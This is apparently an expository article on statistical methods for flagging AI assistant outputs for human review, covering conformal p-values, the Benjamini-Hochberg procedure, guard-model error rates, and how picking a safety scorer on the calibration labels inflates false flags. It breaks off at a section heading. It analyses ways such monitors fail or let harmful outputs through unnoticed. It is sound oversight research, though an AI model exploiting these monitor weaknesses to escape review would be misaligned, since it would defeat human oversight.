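# Flagging AI outputs for human review with a bounded share of false flags when the safety scorer was chosen on the same labelled data

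## The review queue and what a bound on false flags promises

Companies that run AI assistants pay people to check some of the assistants' outputs for text that should not have reached a user, such as working instructions for fraud or encouragement for a suicidal person to end their life. There is too much text for people to read all of it, so a program first checks every output and *flags* some, which means it sends them to human review.

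Outputs are picked for review using a *scorer*, a model or rule that gives each output a number, with higher numbers for outputs more likely to be harmful. Ovalle, Proud and colleagues (2026), in *Iris Content Guard*, describe a recent scorer made for logged conversations. It reads a user's request and the assistant's reply, if there is one, and returns 14 numbers between 0 and 1, one per category of harm. A team that wants a single score can take the largest. Someone still has to choose the cutoff for flagging an output. The developers provide a default of 0.5 but advise teams to choose their own using a labelled sample of their conversations, since error rates in live use may differ from those on the developers' benchmark.

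Labels are scarce because a careful person has to judge each output *harmful* (unacceptable) or *benign* (acceptable). The labels come from red-teaming, where testers try to provoke harmful outputs, or from audits, where reviewers read a sample of the logs. A team may end up with only a few hundred of them.

The team would like to use its labelled outputs to guarantee, for instance, that on average no more than a tenth of the flagged outputs in its queue are benign. It can do this by combining conformal p-values, which rank a new output's score among the scores of labelled outputs, with the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which turns many p-values into a set of flags. The standard proof holds only if the team fixed its scorer without looking at the labels used for the ranking. But a team with a few hundred labels and several scorers to choose from has an obvious reason to use the same labels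 both to choose the scorer and to compute the p-values.

### One batch, several error rates

Suppose 10 of 1,000 outputs are harmful, and a scorer's cutoff catches all 10 but also flags 2 percent of the 990 benign outputs, which is about 20. The review queue then holds about 30 outputs, and about two thirds of them are benign.

The *false positive rate* is the share of all benign outputs that get flagged, here 2 percent. *Power* is the share of harmful outputs that get flagged, here 100 percent. Both numbers look good, but the reviewers' experience depends on the *false discovery proportion* (FDP), the share of benign outputs among those flagged in one particular batch. Here it is two-thirds. The false positive rate and the FDP have the same numerator, the 20 benign outputs flagged by mistake, but the false positive rate is a fraction of the 990 benign outputs and the FDP is a fraction of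 the 30 flagged outputs.

Another batch would give another FDP. The *false-flag rate*, which statisticians call the false discovery rate or FDR, is the FDP averaged over chance, meaning over which outputs happen to arrive and which happen to be in the labelled set. With V for the number of false flags (flags on benign outputs) and R for the number of all flags,

FDP = V / max(R, 1)

FDR = E[ V / max(R, 1) ]

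where E stands for the expected value. The maximum in the denominator makes a batch with no flags count as zero. Bai and Jin (2024), in *Optimized Conformal Selection*, use this definition, and the guarantee they want is that the FDR stays at or below a target q that the user names in advance.

A cap on the false positive rate does not limit the share of flags that are false. Ovalle and colleagues report that their scorer catches 93.2 percent of harmful responses when it may flag at most 5 percent of safe ones, well ahead of the open models they compared it with. At those rates, if 10 of 1,000 responses were harmful, the queue would hold about 50 safe responses and 9 harmful ones, so about 84 percent of the flags would be false. To calculate that share from the false positive rate, a team has to know how common harm is in its traffic, and it usually doesn't.

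Bounding the share of false flags also requires a fairly precise estimate of the false positive rate, which is hard to get with few labels. In *SITO*, a commissioned study, Tuzhykov (2026) tested a commercial text-safety service on synthetic messages. In the test on English romance scams, the service flagged none of the more than 100 harmless messages, but the 95 percent interval for its false positive rate still extended up to 3.2 percent. If 1 message in 100 is harmful, Tuzhykov's cautious calculation then supports only the claim that at least a fifth of the flags are right.

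*Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (Cognetti and Krishnamachari, November 2026) shows both rates on real model outputs. Cognetti and Krishnamachari tested Jev, a commercial model that returns a probability for any yes-or-no judgement a developer specifies. They sent a small language model 970 prompts, 720 labelled harmful and 250 labelled safe. In one set-up, Jev scored each prompt first, and if that score fell in a middle range, it also scored the language model's answer before release. This output review covered 79 answers, 43 of them to safe prompts. It blocked 13 answers, six of them to safe prompts.

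So the false discovery proportion was 6/13, or 46 percent, and the false positive rate was 6/250, or 2.4 percent. (Counting only the safe-prompt answers that reached the second check gives 6/43, or 14 percent, so a vendor's false positive rate is hard to interpret without its denominator.) Because a prompt's label doesn't settle whether the answer is harmful, one of the coauthors read all 13 blocked answers and judged six of them harmless, though not necessarily the same six. With only 13 flags, a 95 percent interval around 46 percent runs from roughly 23 to 71 percent. The safe prompts came from XSTest, a collection of innocent questions that sound dangerous, such as how best to choke an opponent in judo. Ordinary traffic would trigger the filter less often, but it would also contain far fewer harmful prompts, so the queue would hold fewer correct flags too.

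### What an average of one in ten allows

A false-flag rate of 0.10 is an average over batches, so a single batch can be far worse. For example, nine batches with no false flags and a tenth with only false flags average exactly 0.10. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2022) point out in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* that the basic conformal guarantee also averages over the labelled sets that different teams might draw. A team with an unlucky set may therefore run above the target batch after batch without violating the guarantee.

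Still, Bates and colleagues think the FDR is sensible to bound when every flag costs money to follow up, as when a bank has to check suspicious transactions by hand. The same reasoning applies to a review queue. Bounding the FDR also works better than capping the false positive rate when a batch contains no harmful outputs. Every flag is then false, so the FDP is 1 if the team flags anything. Holding the FDR to 0.10 over such batches therefore means flagging nothing at least nine times out of ten. A cutoff that flags 5 percent of benign outputs would send reviewers about 50 every time.

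The bound does not limit missed harm. A team that flags nothing has a false-flag rate of zero, but its power is also zero. In a less extreme case, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, built a test queue of 720 AI answers, half of them wrong, and allowed 144 reviews. Their subject is factual error, but the same arithmetic applies to harm. When they ranked the answers by estimated risk, about 142 of the 144 reviewed answers were wrong, so almost no flags were false. Yet 60.5 percent of the wrong answers went unreviewed, because there were 360 wrong answers and only 144 reviews.

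Misses can also be more common in the categories where they do the most harm. At the 5 percent limit, the scorer of Ovalle and colleagues caught 78.6 percent of harmful requests overall but 61.1 percent of those about chemical weapons. A bound on false flags doesn't measure power, so a team that cares about such a category has to measure power there separately, on labelled harmful examples.

### Why teams compare scorers on labelled data

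Scorers differ in which mistakes they make and how often, so a team has reason to use some of its labels to choose a scorer instead of keeping them all for setting the flags. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) recast seven public safety benchmarks as a single task of deciding whether to flag an item, with about 200 items from each benchmark and roughly equal numbers of harmful and benign ones. Among the general-purpose language models in the comparison, Llama-3.1-8B flagged 85 percent of the benign items and missed 8 percent of the harmful ones, while OLMo-2-7B flagged 10 percent and missed 54 percent.

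Models trained specially for moderation, often called guard models, also differ. The first two columns below are Hu's measurements, averaged over six of the benchmarks. The last two are calculated from them, assuming the measured rates also hold in a batch that is half harmful or 1 percent harmful.

| Guard model | Benign items flagged | Harmful items missed | False share of flags, half harmful | False share of flags, 1% harmful |
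|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 4.8% | 34.5% | 7% | 88% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 3.8% | 50.2% | 7% | 88% |
| WildGuard 7B | 13.1% | 10.9% | 13% | 94% |
| Aegis 7B | 18.7% | 16.7% | 18% | 96% |

WildGuard looks like the best compromise here, but its training data overlapped with one of the benchmarks, as did Aegis's, which probably inflates both models' results. The cutoffs are also the models' defaults. A team with a review queue would raise them until far fewer benign outputs reached reviewers, which could change how the four models rank.

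None of this determines which scorer suits a team's own traffic. Hu found that Mistral-7B leaned towards missing harm on one benchmark (22 percent of benign items flagged, 38 percent of harmful ones missed) and heavily towards false alarms on another (65 percent and 4 percent). Error rates also depend on the prompt. On a benchmark of everyday moral judgements, OLMo-2-7B flagged 3 percent of the benign items and missed 80 percent of the harmful ones. When Hu swapped the letters that stood for "flag" and "do not flag", the same model flagged 73 percent and missed 2 percent. One model under two prompts is effectively two scorers, so a team can build a long list of candidates without downloading more models.

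The right model also depends on how common harm is in the traffic and how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm. If the two errors are equally bad and at most 1 item in 20 is harmful, OLMo-2-7B has the lowest total loss from errors of the general-purpose models in Hu's comparison, even though it misses more than half of the harmful items. Other models do better when misses are much worse or harm is common. A public leaderboard can't show which model is best for a particular company, so the natural step is to compare the candidates on the company's own labels. Hu lists model selection among the benchmark's intended uses.

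### Exchangeability

The promise about the queue depends on the labelled outputs and the new ones being *exchangeable*, meaning that every order in which they might have turned up is equally likely. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) formally defines exchangeability as the joint distribution staying the same under every reordering.

Draws are exchangeable if reordering them doesn't change their joint probability. For example, if two conversations are drawn at random from ten without replacement, the chance of drawing conversation A and then conversation B is 1/10 × 1/9, or 1/90, and the chance of drawing B and then A is the same. These draws are exchangeable but not independent, since A cannot come up twice. Independent draws from one fixed source are also exchangeable, so exchangeability is the weaker condition.

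Suppose there are 199 outputs labelled benign and one new, unlabelled output that is also benign. A scorer fixed beforehand scores all 200. If the 200 outputs are exchangeable and no two scores tie, the new output is equally likely to hold any of the 200 ranks, so it has a 1 in 200 chance of the highest score and a 1 in 20 chance of landing in the top ten. This holds however good or bad the scorer is, and it requires no model of what AI outputs look like. If a new output outscores nearly all of the benign ones, then either it is not benign or a rare event has occurred whose probability is known exactly.

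One way to test for exchangeability is to imagine shuffling the 200 outputs and asking a colleague to pick out the new one. If the colleague could do better than 1 in 200, the outputs are not exchangeable. Red-team data often fails this test because prompts written by professional red-teamers don't read like those of ordinary users.

### The running example

The examples from here on use one made-up team. It has 400 labelled outputs, 199 benign and 201 harmful, and five candidate scorers, which could be five guard models or one model under five prompts. The team wants to flag some outputs in a new, unlabelled batch of 1,000, with a false-flag rate of at most q = 0.10. If it flags 40, it expects about four of them to be benign outputs that waste the reviewers' time.

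The team uses the 199 outputs labelled benign as *calibration data*, ranking each new output's score against theirs. A new score can take 200 positions among them, which keeps the numbers round. The team uses the outputs labelled harmful to measure how much harm each scorer catches. Half of the labelled set is harmful because the team went looking for harm, and the share in the new batch is surely much lower. So the team cannot count false flags among the 400 labelled outputs and expect the same proportion later. If a scorer catches every harmful output and has a 2 percent false positive rate, about 4 of its 205 flags on the labelled set would be false, compared with 20 of its 30 flags on the batch at the start of this section.

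The team ran all five scorers on the 400 labelled outputs, chose one based on the results, and now wants to use the 199 benign outputs among them as calibration data for that scorer. According to Bai and Jin, the standard theory requires a scorer constructed independently of both the calibration data and the new outputs. This team's scorer is not independent of the calibration data, because the team used those data to choose it. If the team had chosen one of the five before anyone saw a label, it could have applied the standard method and obtained its bound on false flags.

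The Jev study raises a small version of the same worry. Cognetti and Krishnamachari tuned their cutoffs on 60 percent of the prompts so that the system refused no more than 10 percent of the safe ones. On the remaining 40 percent, it refused 14 percent of the safe prompts. There were only about 100 of these, so the four extra refusals could well be luck. Cognetti and Krishnamachari also adjusted only the cutoffs of one scorer, whereas the team in the example chose among five scorers. Does the bound of 0.10 still hold if the team also used the 400 labels to choose the scorer?

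## How conformal p-values and Benjamini-Hochberg bound false flags for a fixed scorer

If the team had chosen one of its five scorers before anyone labelled an output, it could use conformal p-values to measure how unusual each new score would be for a benign output. It could then use the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure (BH) to decide how unusual a score must be for the output to be flagged.

### A p-value from a rank

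A *p-value* is a number between 0 and 1 that measures the evidence against a hypothesis, with smaller values meaning stronger evidence. Here the hypothesis is that a particular new output is benign. The p-value is *valid* if, for every t, a benign output has at most a probability t of getting a p-value of t or less. For example, at most one benign output in twenty should get a p-value of 0.05 or less.

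Bates and colleagues compute the p-value from benign calibration outputs alone. If there are n₀ of them,

p = (1 + number of benign calibration outputs scoring at least as high as the new output) / (n₀ + 1)

(In their paper, low scores are suspicious, so the comparison is reversed.) If three of the team's 199 benign outputs score at least as high as a new output, its p-value is 4/200, or 0.02. If none do, it is 1/200, or 0.005, the smallest possible value.

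The p-value is valid because exchangeability makes a benign new output equally likely to hold any of the 200 ranks. Without ties, the p-value is the rank from the top divided by 200, so it takes each of the values 1/200, 2/200 and so on up to 1 with equal probability. The chance that it is 0.02 or less is exactly 4/200. When t falls between two of these values, the chance of a p-value at or below t is less than t. For example, it is still 4/200 when t is 0.023. A tie counts as "at least as high" and can only raise the p-value, so ties make the method more conservative.

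The extra 1 in the numerator counts the new output itself. Without it, an output that outscored all 199 would get a p-value of zero, which would wrongly imply that no benign output could score that high.

This argument doesn't depend on the harmful outputs, so the p-values of benign outputs stay valid even if the harmful ones come from attacks that nobody had thought of when the team collected its labels. With a useless scorer, the team loses only power, since harmful outputs get p-values as large as those of benign ones.

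### Using the harmful labels too

The formula leaves out the 201 harmful outputs in the labelled set. Jin and Candès (2022), in *Selection by Prediction with Conformal p-values*, use labels of both kinds. They wanted to shortlist items whose unknown outcome is probably good, such as job applicants or drug molecules. Their method needs a score V(x, y) for an item x with label y, and V must never fall when y rises. For a yes-or-no label they recommend a "clipped" score,

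V(x, y) = M·y − s(x)

where s(x) is the scorer's number, y is 1 for harmful and 0 for benign, and M is a constant more than twice the size of any score.

Each calibration output gets its V from its true label. A new output has no label, so it gets the V it would have if it were benign, which is −s(x). The p-value then counts the calibration outputs whose V is no higher than the new output's. A benign calibration output meets that condition when it scores at least as high as the new output, exactly as before. A harmful one has V = M − s(x), which is higher than any V a new output can have, so it never enters the count. It only adds one to the denominator. With n calibration outputs of both kinds,

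mixed p = (1 + number of benign calibration outputs scoring at least as high) / (n + 1)

mixed p = (n₀ + 1)/(n + 1) × benign-only p

Jin and Candès break ties at random instead of counting them all. For the team, the factor is 200/401, so adding the harmful labels would roughly halve every p-value.

The mixed p-value is valid only in a weaker sense. Jin and Candès guarantee only that the probability of an output being benign *and* having a p-value of t or less is at most t. If half of the labelled set is benign, a benign output has roughly a 10 percent chance of a mixed p-value of 0.05 or less. That is acceptable if only half of the new outputs are benign too, since 10 percent of one half is 5 percent. In effect, the mixed p-value uses the share of harmful labels to estimate how common harm is among new outputs. The team's labelled set greatly overstates that, so the team has to use the benign-only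 p-value.

Using only benign examples loses little power when nearly all of a representative calibration set is benign, because (n₀ + 1)/(n + 1) is then close to one and the two p-values are nearly equal. Jin and Candès compared both versions on 41,127 compounds screened against HIV, about 3 percent of which were active. With false picks limited to at most 10 percent on average, the mixed version found 7.9 percent of the active compounds and the version that uses only inactive compounds found 7.4 percent. The mixed version had much more power on a small recruitment dataset where many applicants were qualified.

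### Benjamini-Hochberg on eight outputs

A fixed cutoff on the p-value caps only the false positive rate. To bound the share of flags that are false, the cutoff has to depend on how many outputs in the batch look suspicious. Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg published a rule for this in 1995:

1. Sort the m p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the k-th smallest with the line q·k/m.
3. Find the largest k whose p-value is on or below its line, and flag the k outputs with the smallest p-values. If there is no such k, flag nothing.

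Here is a batch of eight, with p-values computed against the team's 199 benign outputs and q = 0.10.

| k | Benign calibration outputs scoring at least as high | p-value | Line 0.10·k/8 | On or below? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.005 | 0.0125 | yes |
| 2 | 2 | 0.015 | 0.0250 | yes |
| 3 | 8 | 0.045 | 0.0375 | no |
| 4 | 10 | 0.055 | 0.0500 | no |
| 5 | 11 | 0.060 | 0.0625 | yes |
| 6 | 41 | 0.210 | 0.0750 | no |
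| 7 | 95 | 0.480 | 0.0875 | no |
| 8 | 165 | 0.830 | 0.1000 | no |

The largest k with a "yes" is 5, so BH flags the top five outputs, including the third and fourth, even though their p-values are above their own thresholds.

To see the reasoning behind the line, suppose we flag every output with a p-value of t or less. Even if all eight outputs were benign, we would flag at most 8t of them on average, because the p-values are valid. At t = 0.060, that is 0.48 false flags among five flags, or 9.6 percent, which is within the target. A cutoff of 0.055 gives 0.44 among four, or 11 percent, and a cutoff of 0.210 gives 1.68 among six, or 28 percent. BH uses the largest cutoff at which this estimate is at most q. This isn't yet a proof, because the cutoff depends on the p-values.

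BH can flag the same output in one batch but not in another. The third output, with a p-value of 0.045, was flagged only because others in its batch also had low p-values. If the other seven p-values had all been above 0.2, BH would have flagged nothing.

The older Bonferroni correction flags only outputs with p-values of q/m or less, which bounds the chance of even one false flag. In the table it would flag only one output. In a batch of 1,000 it would require a p-value of 0.0001 or less, which no output can reach with 199 calibration scores. Jin and Candès found that it had almost no power in their simulations.

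Conformal p-values keep the order of the scores, so BH always flags from the top of the scorer's list and decides only how many items to flag. Running it does not improve a bad scorer. *Abstention Spends Its Budget on Local Label Variance More Than on Novelty* (2026), a study of molecular screening, found that molecules picked with conformal p-values and BH were good picks 66.1 percent of the time, against 65.7 percent for the same number taken from the top of the model's ranking.

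### Why a shared calibration set does no damage

All 1,000 p-values depend on the same 199 calibration scores. If the team happened to draw few of the benign outputs that sound alarming, every new p-value comes out too small, or too large if it drew many. The p-values are therefore positively dependent. Even if each p-value is valid on its own, BH's bound is not guaranteed under every kind of dependence.

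Bates and colleagues show that the correlation between the p-values of any two benign outputs is 1/(n₀ + 2), which is 1/201 for the team. Even correlations this small add up over a large batch. They illustrate this with Fisher's combination test, which pools all the p-values in a batch to test whether it contains any outliers. When the batch is three times the size of a large calibration set, a test meant to raise a false alarm 5 percent of the time raises one 20.5 percent of the time. For the worst tenth of calibration sets, the rate is about 72 percent or more. The team's batch is five times the size of its calibration set, and the formula behind the 20.5 percent figure gives an average false alarm rate of about 25 percent.

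BH remains valid when the p-values share a calibration set because it bounds the expected value of a ratio, the false discovery proportion. Each false flag adds 1/R to that proportion, where R is the number of flags. A calibration set that makes one benign output look suspicious makes the others look more suspicious too, so R tends to be large when that output is flagged, and the false flag adds less to the proportion. Fisher's test instead sums the evidence across p-values, so when they are all too small, the errors accumulate.

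This property is called *positive regression dependence on a subset*, or PRDS. It means that as the p-value of a given benign output rises, the probability never falls for any event that can't stop being true when p-values go up, such as "at least 900 of the p-values exceed 0.1". Benjamini and Daniel Yekutieli proved in 2001 that BH keeps its bound under PRDS, and Bates and colleagues proved that conformal p-values satisfy PRDS when scores don't tie.

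### The theorem, and where it needs a fixed scorer

A recent statement of the benign-only result comes from Choi (2026), in *Conformal Selection under Prevalence Shift*. Suppose that

- the team fixed its scorer independently of the calibration outputs and the new outputs;
- the calibration outputs and the new outputs are independent samples;
- benign outputs have the same distribution of scores in both.

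Then BH at level q, applied to the benign-only p-values, gives

FDR ≤ q × m₀/m ≤ q

where m₀ is the number of benign outputs among the m new ones. Ties are allowed, and the share and character of harmful outputs may differ between the labelled set and the batch. With 990 benign outputs in 1,000, the bound is 0.099.

Choi also gives a short proof that works directly with ranks. A benign new output j adds 1/R to the false discovery proportion if BH flags it, and nothing otherwise. It is enough to show that j adds at most q/m on average, because summing over the m₀ benign outputs then gives the bound.

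Suppose we pool j's score with the 199 calibration scores. We know all 200 pooled scores and the scores of the other 999 new outputs, but not which pooled score is j's. By exchangeability, j's score is equally likely to be any of the 200. If it is the s-th highest, j's p-value is s/200 (ignoring ties), and the other 199 are the calibration scores.

Now let s increase, so that j moves down the pool. Its own p-value rises. Each time j takes a lower score, the calibration set gets a higher one back, so the other new outputs' p-values rise or stay the same. The number of flags can therefore only fall or stay the same. Write R(s) for the number of flags BH would make with j's p-value set to zero and the rest as they are when j has rank s. BH flags j exactly when s/200 ≤ q·R(s)/m, and in that case R(s) is the actual number of flags. The left side rises with s and the right side doesn't, so BH flags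 j at every rank from 1 down to some last rank L and at none below it. On average, j adds

(1/200) × [1/R(1) + … + 1/R(L)] ≤ L / (200 × R(L)) ≤ q/m

The first inequality holds because R(L) is the smallest of the counts, and the second because BH still flags j at rank L. If BH never flags j, then j adds zero.

The argument relies on the fixed scorer twice. First, j is equally likely to have any score in the pool only if swapping j with a calibration output leaves the scorer unchanged. Second, all 1,199 scores must stay the same when j moves down the pool. The proof doesn't cover a scorer that the team chose by looking at the calibration outputs, because replacing one of those outputs with j might have led the team to choose a different scorer, which could change every score.

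A scorer counts as fixed if its training was independent of the calibration and test data, and Jin and Candès allow any prediction model that meets this condition. A public guard model with a prompt written in advance qualifies. Jin and Candès also note that the cutoff between interesting and uninteresting outcomes must not depend on the calibration data. A team that labels severity from 1 to 5 and counts 4 and above as harmful should therefore choose that cutoff in advance. Choi adds that the theorem covers one procedure specified in advance, not a choice among several after seeing which selects the most.

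Jin and Candès prove a version that doesn't require independent samples, only that the calibration scores and each new score are exchangeable given the scores of the rest of the batch. This covers a team that labels a random sample of outputs from a finite log and treats the rest of the log as its batch.

### With 199 benign labels, at least 50 flags or none

A team can satisfy every condition of the theorem and still get an empty queue. With n₀ benign calibration outputs, no p-value is smaller than 1/(n₀ + 1). To flag k outputs, BH needs the k-th smallest p-value to be at most qk/m, so

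1/(n₀ + 1) ≤ qk/m

n₀ ≥ m/(qk) − 1

For the team, the smallest possible p-value is 1/200, and 1/200 ≤ 0.10 × k/1,000 gives k ≥ 50, so BH flags either no outputs or at least 50. It flags exactly 50 only if 50 new outputs each outscore all 199 benign calibration outputs. BH also flags outputs with a p-value of 2/200 if at least 100 outputs have p-values of 2/200 or lower.

| Smallest number of flags wanted from 1,000 outputs at q = 0.10 | Benign calibration outputs needed |
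|---|---|
| 5 | 1,999 |
| 10 | 999 |
| 20 | 499 |
| 40 | 249 |
| 50 | 199 |

So a queue of 40 flags is out of the team's reach until it has 50 more benign labels.

Suppose 10 of the 1,000 outputs are harmful, and a perfect scorer ranks all 10 above every benign output. Any non-empty queue still has at least 50 outputs, so at least 40 are benign and the false discovery proportion is at least 80 percent. By the theorem, the average proportion across batches is at most 0.099. Dividing 0.099 by 0.8 shows that BH can flag something in at most 12.4 percent of batches. Choi derives this limit in general and notes that power can't exceed it either. The 10 percent guarantee would hold, but the team's queue would be empty in about seven of every eight batches or more, and would contain mostly false flags in the rest.

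Something similar happened on real data in the molecular study, where conformal selection with a target of 0.10 picked nothing in 67 percent of runs. The average false share was 0.139, with an interval from 0 to 0.306, which includes the target but is too wide to test it well.

Waiting for a bigger batch doesn't help, because the minimum number of flags stays at 5 percent of the batch. Filtering out outputs that look obviously safe doesn't help either, because the team would have to filter the calibration outputs in the same way and would lose them at about the same rate as new ones. The team could accept a looser target of q = 0.50, which lowers the minimum to 10 flags, but half of them may then be false on average.

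Collecting more benign labels is the better remedy. Choi calculates that when 1 percent of outputs are harmful, power can approach 100 percent in large batches only with a good enough scorer and at least 900 benign calibration outputs, and the team has 199. Benign outputs are easy to collect when harm is rare, since a reviewer who reads 100 random outputs from the logs will find about 99 of them. Labelling roughly 700 more random outputs would make up the shortfall, whereas another round of red-teaming aimed at producing harm might add hardly any benign labels.

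### What the average runs over

The theorem averages over calibration sets as well as batches, but the team uses only one calibration set. Bates and colleagues show how much the true false positive rate varies from one calibration set to another. If a team flags every output with a p-value of j/(n₀ + 1) or less, and the scorer has no ties, the rate follows a Beta(j, n₀ + 1 − j) distribution. The team's smallest cutoff, 1/200, gives Beta(1, 199), which has a mean of 0.5 percent. The chance that the true rate is above 1 percent is 0.99 to the power of 199, or 13.5 percent, so about one team in seven using this cutoff would send reviewers more than twice the intended share of benign outputs.

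Bates and colleagues raise the ordinary p-values to get stricter ones that hold for a stated share of calibration sets, such as 90 percent. Small p-values rise steeply. With 1,000 calibration outputs, the smallest possible p-value goes from about 0.001 to 0.0046. With the team's 199, it would go from 0.005 to about 0.023, and BH would then have to flag at least about 230 of the batch's 1,000 outputs or none. *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (2026) addresses the further problem of limiting the share of false flags in a single batch.

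### Releasing outputs without review

The same mathematics can select outputs that people do not need to check. In *Conformal Alignment*, Gui, Jin and Ren (2024) start from the hypothesis that an output is bad, meaning it fails a criterion a human expert would apply. Selecting an output then means trusting it enough to use it. In their main example, a model writes reports on chest X-rays. Reports that pass go to doctors, and human experts can handle the rest.

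Gui and colleagues split the labelled examples at random into two parts. They train a predictor of output quality on one part and use the other only for calibration, which keeps the scorer independent of the calibration data. Their p-value is the mixed p-value with the roles of good and bad outputs reversed. It adds one to the number of bad calibration outputs whose predicted quality is at least as high as the new output's, then divides by the size of the whole calibration set plus one. BH then bounds the expected share of released outputs that are bad. A false selection here lets a bad output through instead of wasting a reviewer's time.

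That changes which targets make sense. If 1 percent of the team's outputs are harmful, it could release everything and still meet a target of 10 percent. A target of 0.1 percent would rule that out, but the team could then release nothing if it computed p-values only against its 201 harmful outputs. Those p-values can't be below 1/202, or about 0.005, and at that target Benjamini-Hochberg releases only outputs with p-values of 0.001 or less.

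When bad outputs are common, a team can release only a limited share of outputs. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, studies a related guarantee that doesn't use BH. If a model's error rate is 24 percent and at most 10 percent of released outputs may be errors, any method must hold back at least 15.6 percent of the outputs, however good its scorer. Kotte's guarantee also requires that a score combined from several others be fixed independently of the calibration sample.

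*Provable Selective Auto-labeling with Reliability Guarantees* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2025) applies the reversed method to data labelling. An AI model labels every item, and the procedure accepts some of those labels without a human check while bounding the expected share of wrong ones. Plain BH with p-values computed only against wrong labels accepts far too few labels. If the model is right 95 percent of the time and the target is 5 percent, BH holds the error to 5 percent of 5 percent, or 0.25 percent. The paper therefore multiplies the target by (n + 1)/(n₀ + 1), where n₀ here counts the wrong labels among n calibration items. This is equivalent to using the mixed p-value. The mixed p-value is safer here than for the red-teaming team, because someone labelling a large pool can draw the calibration items at random from it.

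On a set of hard mathematics problems, with a target of 5 percent, 4.72 percent of the labels the procedure accepted were wrong on average, compared with 11.32 percent for a method without the guarantee. On another mathematics benchmark, with the same target, the procedure accepted 95.27 percent of the correct labels, while the strongest alternative accepted 43.08 percent.

A broken guarantee is harder to notice when the method selects outputs to release without review. Reviewers who work through a queue of flagged outputs see every false flag, so after a few batches the team can tell whether the share is far above 10 percent. No reviewer reads the released outputs, so a scorer chosen on the calibration labels could let through too many bad ones for a long time unnoticed.

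## What goes wrong when the calibration labels also choose the scorer

If the team keeps whichever of its five scorers does best on the labelled outputs and then calibrates it on the 199 benign ones among them, the p-values come out too small on average. The chosen scorer did best partly because it is good and partly by luck, and some of that luck was giving low scores to these particular 199 outputs. That luck doesn't carry over to new benign outputs, so they look unusually harmful compared with the calibration set. Huo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Unified Conformalized Multiple Testing with Full Data Efficiency*, warn that using the same data to select a model and run the tests would normally inflate the false discovery rate. The size of the inflation depends on how the team used the labels to choose the scorer.

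### Five ways to use the labels twice

The simplest way to choose a scorer with the calibration labels is to list several scorers and keep the one with the fewest errors on the labelled outputs. This causes a problem only because it reuses the benign outputs. The benign-only p-value doesn't use the harmful outputs, so a team that compared its scorers on the 201 harmful outputs alone would still choose its scorer independently of its calibration data. But that comparison would favour a scorer that flags everything, so in practice teams also count errors on benign outputs.

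A team may instead run the whole procedure with every scorer and keep the one that flags the most outputs in the new batch, which Bai and Jin call the greedy approach. A queue can be long because its scorer found more harmful outputs or because it happened to give the calibration outputs low scores, and the team can't tell which from the number of flags. So the longest queue may not contain the largest number of harmful outputs, even though every queue has the same nominal bound of 10 percent false flags.

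Training the scorer on the calibration labels can cause the same problem. A team with only 400 labels may not want to set any aside, so it fine-tunes a classifier on all of them and then calibrates it on the 199 benign outputs. The classifier was trained to treat those outputs as benign, so it will tend to score them lower than benign outputs it wasn't trained on.

Many scorers are language models that follow a written instruction, or *judge prompt*, asking, for example, how likely a reply is to help someone commit fraud. A team can improve the prompt by reading the labelled outputs that the model gets wrong and adding a sentence about each kind of mistake. Different labels would have led the team to write different drafts, so writing ten drafts is not the same as choosing among ten fixed scorers. Even if the team learned only whether each new draft beat the previous one, ten comparisons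 could lead to any of 2¹⁰, or 1,024, prompts.

Finally, the problem can arise even when a team tunes nothing itself. Red-team collections are often public, so the developer of a guard model may have trained it on the same collection that the team later uses for calibration. The scorer then depends on the calibration data. Such overlap occurred with WildGuard and Aegis in Hu's comparison.

### Why the winner's p-values are too small

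Suppose all five scorers are equally good, so that at some cutoff each flags 2 percent of benign outputs, and they make their mistakes independently. On 199 benign outputs, a scorer makes about four mistakes on average, but one may make six and another only two. The lowest of the five counts averages 1.9, so the scorer with the fewest mistakes appears to have a false positive rate of about 0.9 percent. Its actual rate is still 2 percent, so it makes about 20 mistakes on the 990 benign outputs in a new batch, the same as the others would.

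This error makes the p-values too small. With a scorer fixed in advance, a new output right at the cutoff gets a p-value of about (1 + 4)/200, or 0.025. With the winning scorer, it gets about (1 + 1.9)/200, or 0.014. More new outputs therefore get p-values below any threshold BH might use.

Bai and Jin point out that the standard proof needs the p-values to be valid and positively dependent, and that choosing the scorer this way undermines both conditions. Swapping a calibration output with a new one can change which scorer is chosen, so the p-values are no longer valid. Positive dependence also becomes hard to prove, because the chosen scorer is a complicated function of all the data.

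### The smallest case

A case with one benign calibration output, one benign new output and K useless scorers is enough to prove that the effect is real. Each scorer gives each output an independent random score between 0 and 1. The p-value is 1/2 if the new output scores higher than the calibration output and 1 if it scores lower. For a scorer fixed in advance, the two values are equally likely.

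Now suppose the team keeps the scorer that gives the calibration output its lowest score. The new output's score under that scorer is still an ordinary random draw, because the team did not use it in the choice. There are therefore K + 1 independent draws to compare: the calibration output's K scores and the new output's one score. The p-value is 1 only if the new output has the lowest of them all, which happens with probability 1/(K + 1). So

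P(p = 1/2) = K/(K + 1)

This is 2/3 for two scorers, 5/6 for the team's five and 0.9 for nine. A valid p-value would be 1/2 or less at most half the time.

A numerical example shows how exchangeability fails. Suppose one scorer gives output A 0.3 and output B 0.5, while a second gives A 0.6 and B 0.2. If A is the calibration output, the team keeps the first scorer because it gives A the lower score, and B outscores A by 0.5 to 0.3. If B is the calibration output, the team keeps the second scorer for the same reason, and A outscores B by 0.6 to 0.2. The new output looks more harmful in both cases. Had the team fixed either scorer in advance, the p-value would have been 1/2 in one order and 1 in the other. A rule that used both outputs in the same way, such as keeping the scorer with the lowest total, would bring the probability that the new output scores higher back to 1/2.

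The scorers in this example are useless, but good scorers can produce the same effect. It depends only on how the scorers rank benign outputs relative to each other, and a scorer that catches every harmful output can still rank the benign ones more or less at random. The size of the effect depends on how much these rankings differ between candidates. If all K scorers ranked the benign outputs identically, choosing among them would change no p-value. Five prompts for one model probably give more similar rankings than five separately trained guard models, so choosing among the prompts should do less damage.

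### A ceiling for candidates fixed in advance

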